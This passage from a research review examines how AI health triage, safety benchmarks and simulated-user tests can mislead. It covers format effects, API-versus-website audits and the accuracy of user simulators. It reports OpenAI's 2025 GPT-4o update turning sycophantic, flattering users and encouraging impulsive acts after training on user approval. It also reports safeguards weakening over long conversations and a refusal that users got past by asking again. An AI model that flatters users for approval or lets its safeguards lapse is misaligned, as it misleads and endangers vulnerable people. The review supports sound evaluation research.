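| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
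| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

An evaluator who used only letter answers would have concluded that three of these models could not recognise a dangerous asthma attack. But this was a single case, and not one of the original vignettes.

### The effect reverses

For an expanded version, dated October 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the original 60 vignettes. They also rewrote each vignette as a message that a patient might send, keeping the facts, and had a physician check the rewrites. With each wording, they either required a letter or let the model answer in prose. The models' overall accuracy was:

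| | Letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The models now did 3.1 points better in the exam format (original wording, letter answer) than in the format closest to ordinary use (patient's wording, free-text answer). In March, they had done worse in the exam format. Neither the patient's wording nor the free-text answer explains the drop alone, since free text made little difference with the original wording, and the models did slightly better on the patient's wording when they had to answer with a letter.

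The format mattered much more for the four emergency vignettes. The next table shows how many answers recommended going to the emergency department immediately. Two AI judges scored the free-text answers, and the table gives both counts where they differed.

| | Original wording, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
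| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12/12 | 6/6 | 12/12 | 12/12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12/12 | 1/6 or 5/6 | 3/12 or 6/12 | 12/12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12/12 | 5/6 or 6/6 | 7/12 or 8/12 | 12/12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4/12 | 1/6 | 0/12 | 2/12 |
| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their general claim that natural interaction corrects triage failures. They suggest that the March result differed partly because the scenarios were different and contained fewer measurements, and partly because the team had removed several instructions at once. Removing them together made it impossible to tell which one had mattered.

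The researchers also added an instruction to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs care. With it, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% on the patient-style messages, compared with about 74% in free text. This result comes from a single run. The instruction also made the model choose from four fixed categories, so the clinical advice may not explain all of the improvement.

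### Why prose and letters get different scores

Whenever a judge scored a free-text answer to one of the four emergencies as a miss, the label was C ("within 24–48 hours"). But many of these answers were more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today", so a judge has to round this advice up to "now" or down to C. The judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and disregard any conditions attached, which favoured rounding down.

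The judges' disagreements show how much this rounding can matter. When the models answered the original wording of that case in prose, one judge counted one of the six answers as emergency advice, and the other counted five. Across the prose answers to all four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rate was 46% by one judge's labels and 25% by the other's for the same answers.

Other researchers have rounded the other way. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, experts put any recommendation for urgent same-day assessment in the most urgent of three categories. Under that rule, many of the missed emergencies would count as correct. Scores also depend on whether near misses earn credit. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 chose the exact level in 77.3% of its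 answers about respiratory problems. Its score rose to 88.7% when the researchers also counted alternatives they had accepted in advance.

Physicians can also disagree about the right answer. The three physicians who set the levels for the ChatGPT Health test agreed closely, but they worked from the same guidelines, which one of them had compiled. A physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma case clearly required the emergency department. One physician's opinion is not enough to overturn the published guidelines, but the asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, so other physicians should review it.

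A one-turn test also can't measure how a model responds to the patient's answers, and a better scale would not fix this. Using a keyword search, Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimated that 60% of the free-text answers to the patient-style messages gave advice that was conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included at least one direct question to the patient. Suppose two models ask a patient to check for ketones. When the patient reports a high reading, one says to go to the emergency department and the other says to wait until tomorrow. A test that ends after the first reply gives both models the same score, and a forced-letter test doesn't let them ask.

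Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend continuing the conversation with patient answers that researchers write in advance. Those answers should depend on what the model asks, so that it gets credit for a good question, unlike the answers in the main script used by Hua and colleagues. Asking isn't enough if users don't answer, and most didn't with an early version of Google's redesigned health chatbot. Someone without a ketone meter also needs to notice the part of the model's reply that covers their situation.

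### What the reply leaves unsettled

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region, so they tested other models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send prompts to a model directly. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini and had its own scaffolding.

One comparison suggests that format was not the only cause of the failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 all 16 variations of the original exam prompt for the symptom-only asthma case, and it recommended emergency care every time. ChatGPT Health had done so once. Both systems had to answer the same prompts with a letter, so the difference probably came from the model or the rest of the product.

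Claude Opus 4.6 did so in seven of the 16. On the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, it recommended emergency care in all eight variations without a misleading opinion, but in only one of the eight with a misleading opinion. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that such opinions significantly affected ChatGPT Health only in borderline cases, so a result from one model may not apply to another even when the format is identical.

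The reply also can't show whether forcing a model to answer with a letter changes its advice or only its score, because the letters and the free-text answers came from separate responses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this and gave the October version a narrower title. Their evidence supports the claim that the measured failure rate depends on the format, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe.

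Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer to the reply. Their responses to the peer reviewers are the closest substitute. Girish Nadkarni, who co-wrote the study, gave a narrower account of the findings in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), saying that ChatGPT handled textbook emergencies correctly but had trouble when the case involved an "element of time". His account fits the symptom-only asthma case, which the six models in the October experiment also usually rated below D in every format.

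Another original finding does not depend on the choice of letter. ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to a suicide crisis line, but did so for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. The banner is part of the product, so testing the model through an API would not have revealed the problem. But these conversations also used the exam-style prompt, and the results might differ with ordinary messages.

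### The public website and the API

Most benchmark tests use an API, while most people use a website or an app. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by putting 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT's public website and OpenAI's API. The questions came from SafetyBench and BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. The researchers asked each question three times in each of four conditions, with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses. In the table, a question is inconsistent if its three runs did not all give the same answer.

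| | BBQ: accuracy | BBQ: inconsistent | SafetyBench: accuracy | SafetyBench: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API, no search | 81.9% | 13.1% | 88.5% | 6.4% |
| Website, no search | 79.1% | 14.7% | 85.9% | 12.3% |
| API, search | 77.8% | 19.2% | 80.6% | 12.8% |
| Website, search | 75.9% | 21.2% | 84.4% | 8.4% |

Accuracy was lower with search in every comparison. On BBQ, the differences between the website and the API were small enough that chance could explain them. On SafetyBench, the API was more accurate than the website without search but less accurate with it. Without search, the website was right 85.9% of the time and the API 88.5%. Encarnación and colleagues describe the website's answers in that comparison as about half as likely to be correct, but this misreads an odds ratio.

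Much of the disagreement between website and API answers came from variation between runs of the same question. On BBQ without search, a website answer differed from an API answer in 13.0% of pairs, compared with 8.9% for two API answers and 10.0% for two website answers. The interface therefore added some variation, but most of it occurred even when the interface stayed the same, and an evaluator who ran each question only once would miss it.

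The API and the website differed more in the sources they cited and the explanations they gave than in their accuracy scores. With search on, an average of only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the API's answers and the website's. Some of that difference may come from searches returning different pages each time, so it would help to know how much the cited pages overlap across repeated runs of one interface. On SafetyBench without search, 39.1% of API responses contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% on the website. This could affect how much users rely on the answers, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made users more confident without helping them spot errors.

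Refusals were too rare to support a strong conclusion. The model refused six times, on four BBQ questions, and usually in only one of three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That would be a serious problem for dangerous requests, but BBQ asks about stereotypes in everyday situations, so answering may have been the right behaviour.

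The audit covered one model during one week, and the researchers used the website without logging in, which excluded the effects of memory and personal settings. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test also depends only on which option the model picks, so the interface may matter more when people ask for open-ended advice.

### What a test report needs to disclose

A fuller version of the 52% headline would be: "In January 2026, ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24–48 hours instead of immediate emergency care in 33 of 64 answers about one asthma attack and one case of ketoacidosis, when it had to choose a lettered option and could not ask questions." This is harder to quote, but a reader could not mistake it for a claim about emergencies in general.

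A report therefore has to give the number of responses, the number of distinct cases and the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy on a set of vignettes, half of which required immediate emergency care. A program that always recommended the emergency department would score 50% on that test, but only 13% on the 30 ChatGPT Health vignettes with a single correct answer.

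The report should also include the full prompt and explain how answers were scored. If people or models judged free text, readers need to know the scoring rule, how often the judges disagreed, and whether the errors were towards too much or too little care. The report should also state which product or model the evaluators tested, when, through which interface and with which tools on. Encarnación and colleagues want repeated runs and tests of public interfaces to become standard, and they worry that the US government's draft guidelines for benchmark testing could leave these out if evaluators test only through APIs and measure only accuracy.

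Ramaswamy and colleagues published their prompts, vignettes and responses, which allowed Fraile Navarro and colleagues to test the format. But the original study used only one format, so its readers could not tell how much the format affected the result. Evaluators can measure this effect by running at least some of the cases in a second format. If the failure rate changes from 17% to 50%, they should report both numbers.

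## Can simulated users replace real people?

A researcher who writes a patient's answers in advance can prepare only for the questions they expect the model to ask. A simulated user can respond to anything, so evaluators now use simulated users in many conversational tests. Simulated users are cheap and fast, and they expose real faults, but they are much less reliable at predicting how often a system will fail with human users.

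### How a simulated customer works

Much of the evidence comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task has an instruction that only the simulated customer can read. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know how much each would save. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and "very brief".

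A language model, originally GPT-4, reads the instruction and writes Davis's first message. The agent sees that message, the shop's policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing orders. The agent and the simulated customer take turns until the customer ends the conversation. A program then checks that the database matches the one correct outcome, in which the agent has returned the water bottle and changed nothing else, and that the agent's messages included both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The agent must meet both conditions to pass. The check is quick and needs no human judge, but it misses some errors. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass.

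Simulation also makes it easy to repeat a task. In 2024, a GPT-4o agent completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but had only about a 25% chance of completing the same task eight times in a row. Measuring this with people would take eight new participants for every task, because someone who has done the task before knows what the agent will ask.

### Putting people in the simulator's place

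In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic these customers are. They had 451 adults in the United States play the customers and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but worse with the four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse results to those four models' difficulty following the role-playing instructions.

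The transcripts suggest why most simulated customers were easier to serve. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in polite, complete sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. The human customer kept repeating that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

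Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons into the User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The table describes the parts and gives the scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31 simulators. The last column shows how closely the groups of human participants matched one another.

| Part | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Style, such as message length and politeness | 45.1 | 87.4 |
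| D2 | How much information users give, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| D3 | Questions and expressions of doubt or certainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| D4 | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE) | The agent's success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Eval | Users' ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **USI** | Average of the six | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Each of the four behaviour scores is an average over several habits. If a habit has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is:

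100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Most of these scores compare averages, so a simulator could score well even if all its simulated customers were alike, as long as they resembled the average person.

Simulators also rated the agent too generously. When asked a three-option question about whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations higher than people did, by 55% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

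In 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check, the participant thought the agent had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the check, which may reject a valid solution. Other researchers have also found errors in the benchmark's tasks. But some participants were probably wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may not find out that the agent returned the wrong item until the refund arrives. Asking even real users whether they are satisfied would miss that kind of failure.

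The gap between simulated and ordinary customers may be larger than the study suggests. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role well and answered the survey responsibly. In a test on 51 conversations, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. The filter may therefore have removed some confused or impatient customers along with the careless ones.

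### Errors that an average hides

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the 115 shop tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a company required 70% before release, the choice between these two simulators would decide whether the agent passed.

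The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which they defined by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. To compare simulated and human results, they used a version of expected calibration error (ECE), which Zhou and colleagues later adapted for the USI:

ECE = Σ w<sub>i</sub> × |human success<sub>i</sub> − simulated success<sub>i</sub>|

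Here w<sub>i</sub> is the share of human conversations at difficulty level i. In an invented example with two levels:

| Tasks | Share of conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 70% | 10 points |
| Hard | 50% | 20% | 40% | 10 points |

The average success rate is 55% with both kinds of user, but the calibration error is 20 points.

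Similarly, across the study's 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% of the time with US participants. These rates differ by about 5 points, but the calibration error was 15.1. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

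The way the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the result for the hardest ones. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row. Some tasks in the 0% group may therefore have been hard but not impossible, and the agent would have done better on them in new simulated runs too. Selection is a less convincing explanation for the 60% group, because a score in the middle of the scale could result from either good or bad luck.

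Simulation also hid a large difference between groups of users. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for White Americans who mainly spoke Standard American English, but only 39.4% for Black Americans who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated average of 50.0% was close to the first group's rate but more than 10 points too high for the second. The difference between the groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was also higher for the AAVE speakers, at 20.3 compared with 11.7 for the Standard American English speakers.

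Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was 19 points, although that comparison included only 22 AAVE speakers. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because it recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE. Differences in success between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. But among 18- to 34-year-olds, the calibration error was as high for Indian participants as for AAVE speakers, at 18.9.

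Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people to see who was at fault. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but 24.5% of those with real people. In the conversations with real people, the users alone caused 62.2% of the failures, for example by misunderstanding something or completing only part of the task. A developer who saw only the failures with simulated users would probably work on the agent's mistakes and do too little to help users avoid theirs.

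### Where the two studies differ

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" for agents, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation made the hardest tasks look harder than they were. Both findings can be true because a simulator can overestimate success on average and still underestimate it on some tasks. The studies also used different agents and measured difficulty differently. Zhou and colleagues averaged each task's results over all their simulators, which makes a task less likely to land in the hardest group because of chance failures.

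The two teams agree that simulated customers are too polite but disagree about whether they are too wordy. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and human users wrote messages of similar length, while Zhou and colleagues found that people sent far more very short messages than simulated users did. Both teams studied people acting as customers, so their results may not apply to other settings. In the Oxford medical trial, though, the simulated patients were also too uniform and too successful.

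Telling a simulator to be less polite has mixed effects. When Seshadri and colleagues did this, calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini more detailed instructions to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, but its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

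### What simulation is good for

A simulated customer doesn't have to be realistic to show that an agent can refund the wrong order. If the transcript contains a reasonable request and a wrong refund, the developer has found a fault, even if they don't know how often it would happen with real customers. Someone has to read the transcript to check that the agent was at fault, because simulated users alone caused 40% of the failures Seshadri and colleagues examined. Finding faults this way also spares real people from dealing with a half-trained system.

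Simulation can also cover situations that are rare or would be dangerous to create with real people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has Claude Sonnet 5 play users with assigned personalities and hidden adversarial goals, in conversations of up to six turns. The simulated user adapts to each system's replies, and another model checks whether the conversations covered what the scenario required. That check doesn't show whether a real person in the same situation would write similar messages, and six turns are too few to capture harms that develop over months of use.

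Another advantage of simulated patients is that researchers can change how a patient speaks while keeping everything else the same, which they can't do with real patients. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam and journal cases into conversations with simulated patients, keeping the medical facts of each case the same while varying the patient's education, mood, occupation and command of English. The models' diagnostic accuracy differed by about 7 to 8 points between patients with the lowest and highest levels of education.

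This result is a good reason to investigate whether medical chatbots serve less educated patients worse, but we can't use it to estimate how much worse. The researchers chose their simulator because it stuck closely to the case record, and they did not compare it with real patients. The difference of 7 to 8 points may partly reflect a language model's stereotype of how less educated people talk.

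### Simulators trained on real conversations

Most simulated users are ordinary chatbots, trained to be clear and helpful, that are told to act like customers. In late 2026, several teams instead trained simulators on text written by real users.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained UserLM-2.0 on logs of people using chatbots. They then rewarded it for covering the whole task and for fooling a detector built to distinguish real users from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps, because a simulator facing a fixed detector soon learned a few tricks that always fooled it.

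Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it met basic quality checks, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the task and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. By this measure, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with instructions to act as a user, and 80.2% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6% on tasks with seven parts. The team did not test whether assistants succeed as often with UserLM-2.0 as with people, which is what a safety evaluator would most need to know.

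*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes for simulated and real users, using the human results from Zhou and colleagues. Its simulator, developed mostly at Meta, learned partly from users' explanations of why they sent each message. The simulator's calibration error was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 and 8.1 between groups of people. By this measure, it predicted the agent's success about as well as another group of participants would have. But it scored only 51.8 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people.

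The calibration result is less certain because the simulated and human conversations may have used different agents. Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent in their comparison, but Zhou and colleagues collected the human conversations with GPT-5.2. If the agents did differ, the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the user from the effect of changing the agent.

A simulator can also sound human but predict outcomes badly. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) measured both on the same human data. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the underlying model, a method called PPol produced the simulated customers that an AI judge found hardest to tell from real ones. But the agent's success rate with those customers was 22 points away from its rate with real customers, compared with 9 points for GPT-5.4 Mini with no added personality.

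Kantharuban and Mueller's method, CUE, learns patterns of user behaviour from about 170,000 conversations and turns them into written instructions for a simulator. CUE reduced the error in the success rate from 21 to 12 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, but increased it from 21 to 32 with Llama 3.1 8B. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a method validated with one model will work with another.

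Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulators by how useful they were for training assistants. They trained copies of an assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the copy trained with a role-playing chatbot to the original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with a simulator based on real users' messages 58.1% of the time. This is good evidence that simulators based on real messages are better for training, but people's preferences don't show which assistant is safer.

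### What validation would justify a safety claim

How much validation a simulator needs depends on the claim it is used to support. One believable transcript is enough to show that a system can fail in a particular way, but showing that system A is safer than system B requires evidence that tests with real people would produce the same ranking. A simulator that overestimates the safety of both systems equally would still rank them correctly. But if B is better at handling vague requests and the simulated users never make any, the results won't reflect that advantage.

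Few validation studies have checked whether simulated users produce the same rankings as real people. *KnowSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of users who learn during a conversation, compared the simulator's ranking of test conditions with the ranking from human participants. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that they have not tested whether CUE preserves the ranking of agents.

A claim about how often harm occurs needs the most evidence. Suppose a company will release a system only if it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 5% of conversations, and simulation puts the rate at 3%. If the simulator's estimates are typically wrong by 7 percentage points, the company can't tell whether the true rate is below 5%. Measuring rare harms also requires many human conversations. Zhou and colleagues collected 495. If that many independent conversations contained no serious harm, the true rate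 could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

Evaluators should compare the simulator with real people whose conversations the developers did not use to build it. The comparison should cover the same kinds of users, tasks and harms as the claim, because a simulator that predicts refunds accurately may still predict poorly whether patients follow medical advice. Evaluators should report the error for each important group as well as the average, and repeat at least part of the comparison when the system changes substantially.

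Testing with several simulators is useful but can't replace comparing them with real users, because the simulators may share the same faults. They can also give different estimates of the same problem. *GAUGE* (2026) examines cases in which simulated users seem satisfied although the agent failed. In matched tests, its "satisfied-but-failed" rate was 66.7% with GPT-5.4 as the user and 43.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither rate measures how often real users would be satisfied with a failure.

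Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain and reporting whether the conclusions still hold. This is practical for refunds and flight changes but much harder for conversations with people in a mental health crisis, where deliberately exposing participants to an unsafe system would be unethical. Simulation can reveal dangerous replies in such cases, but estimating how often those replies harm people would require other evidence, such as carefully monitored use or reports of real incidents.

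## What harms appear only after repeated use?

With repeated use, people can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot and get into the habit of letting it make their personal decisions. Safeguards can also fail when a person's warning signs are scattered over a long conversation. Trials lasting a few weeks have found that some chatbots increase attachment and change whom people want to ask for advice. The average effects are small, and researchers have so far found little sign of damage to mental health, although a few weeks may be too short to see it.

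*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply, scored on its own, would pass a standard safety test, but the student gradually comes to depend on the companion emotionally and lets it shape decisions.

Researchers make three criticisms of current tests. First, most tests are static, so they miss effects that accumulate over many conversations. Second, they assume that all users are alike, although people use models in different ways and models may treat them differently, for example by being more toxic towards speakers of African American English. Third, the tests lack construct validity for this kind of harm. A test can identify manipulative language in a reply without showing that it changed anyone's decision.

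Their first principle for better tests is to design scenarios around what users want and how they use the system. For example, a person might rely on an empathetic chatbot and put off professional help, or might trust a biased model and reject a job applicant unfairly. The second is to set out how a model's behaviour could affect people and then measure those effects, including changes in beliefs, feelings and actions. The third is to choose a suitable form of human participation. Besides using simulated users, evaluators can run experiments with people, which can establish causes but are expensive. They can also study chat logs, which show real behaviour but raise privacy problems.

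The student is hypothetical, and the paper is an argument rather than a test of how often such harm occurs. Ibrahim and colleagues also see an important role for model-only tests. They suggest that once an experiment with people has shown that a behaviour causes harm, evaluators can check new models for it automatically, without repeating the experiment.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

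In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the update's release. The update generally did well on the company's automated tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though some covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. Some expert testers who talked to the model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly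 flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally for some time but had no release test for it.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good scores and its testers' vague unease. It released the update because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A model trained to win users' approval is likely to do well when users are tested for approval, so the A/B test was not much of an independent check.

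The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, it promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good
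- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates early
- announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions "evolve over time". But the model's flattery was obvious within days, and a test of single conversations would probably have found it. The episode is stronger evidence against treating users' approval as a measure of safety than for following users for months.

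Later experiments confirm that people often like flattery. Stanford University (2026) reported on a study in *Science* in which agreeable AI made users less empathetic and more convinced they were right, yet users still preferred it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. They tended to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

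### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one plausible explanation is that its safety training has less influence as other text accumulates.

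A model may also miss a problem because the user reveals it gradually. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested this with the help of three community mental health support workers. They wrote a conversation of 21 everyday messages from a user asking for help with things like replying to a friend and cooking with pasta and an egg. They then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep and loss of appetite. In some versions, the user mentioned all five signs in the last message. In others, the user mentioned one in every fifth message.

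Two of the support workers decided how strongly a model should respond in each of nine scenarios, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. An AI judge then classified the model's reply to the last message. The table shows how often each model suggested support at all, and how often its response was at least as strong as both workers expected.

| | Suggested support: signs together | Suggested support: signs spread out | Met the standard: signs together | Met the standard: signs spread out |
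|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |

The two versions of the conversation were equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference. Even after 20 ordinary messages, the models nearly always suggested support when all five signs appeared together. The support workers expected almost the same response in both versions.

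The scoring may exaggerate the failure somewhat. The judge received only the last message and reply, so a model that had already recommended a doctor at message 16 got no credit for it. The standard also didn't penalise overreaction, so a model that interrupted every task to discuss the user's safety would always have met it. The judge was a Claude model and could have favoured the two Claude models, but a researcher's scores for 80 of the replies closely matched its own.

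Peart and colleagues tested the models through an API, without standing instructions, so the results may not apply to products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", temporary notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI reported that its latest safety updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. It didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. This work also focused on acute danger, whereas each sign in the Oxford test was meant to fall short of a crisis on its own.

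That difference may also explain why OpenAI's own figures look so much better. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. A model can follow its developer's crisis rules and still overlook someone who only hints at trouble. In simulations based on documented cases, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that 54.8% of harmful replies came in the first two stages of a crisis, when people expressed distress indirectly.

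Safeguards don't always get worse as conversations get longer. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a safety system built for mental health conversations and found no significant difference between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. Too few conversations went beyond 18 turns to be confident about them.

Families have alleged in US lawsuits that chatbots reinforced delusions, encouraged emotional dependence or contributed to deaths. In one case that Peart and colleagues cite, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. A settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true, and even a proven case would not show how common such harm is.

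### What the longitudinal trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They registered their questions in advance, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

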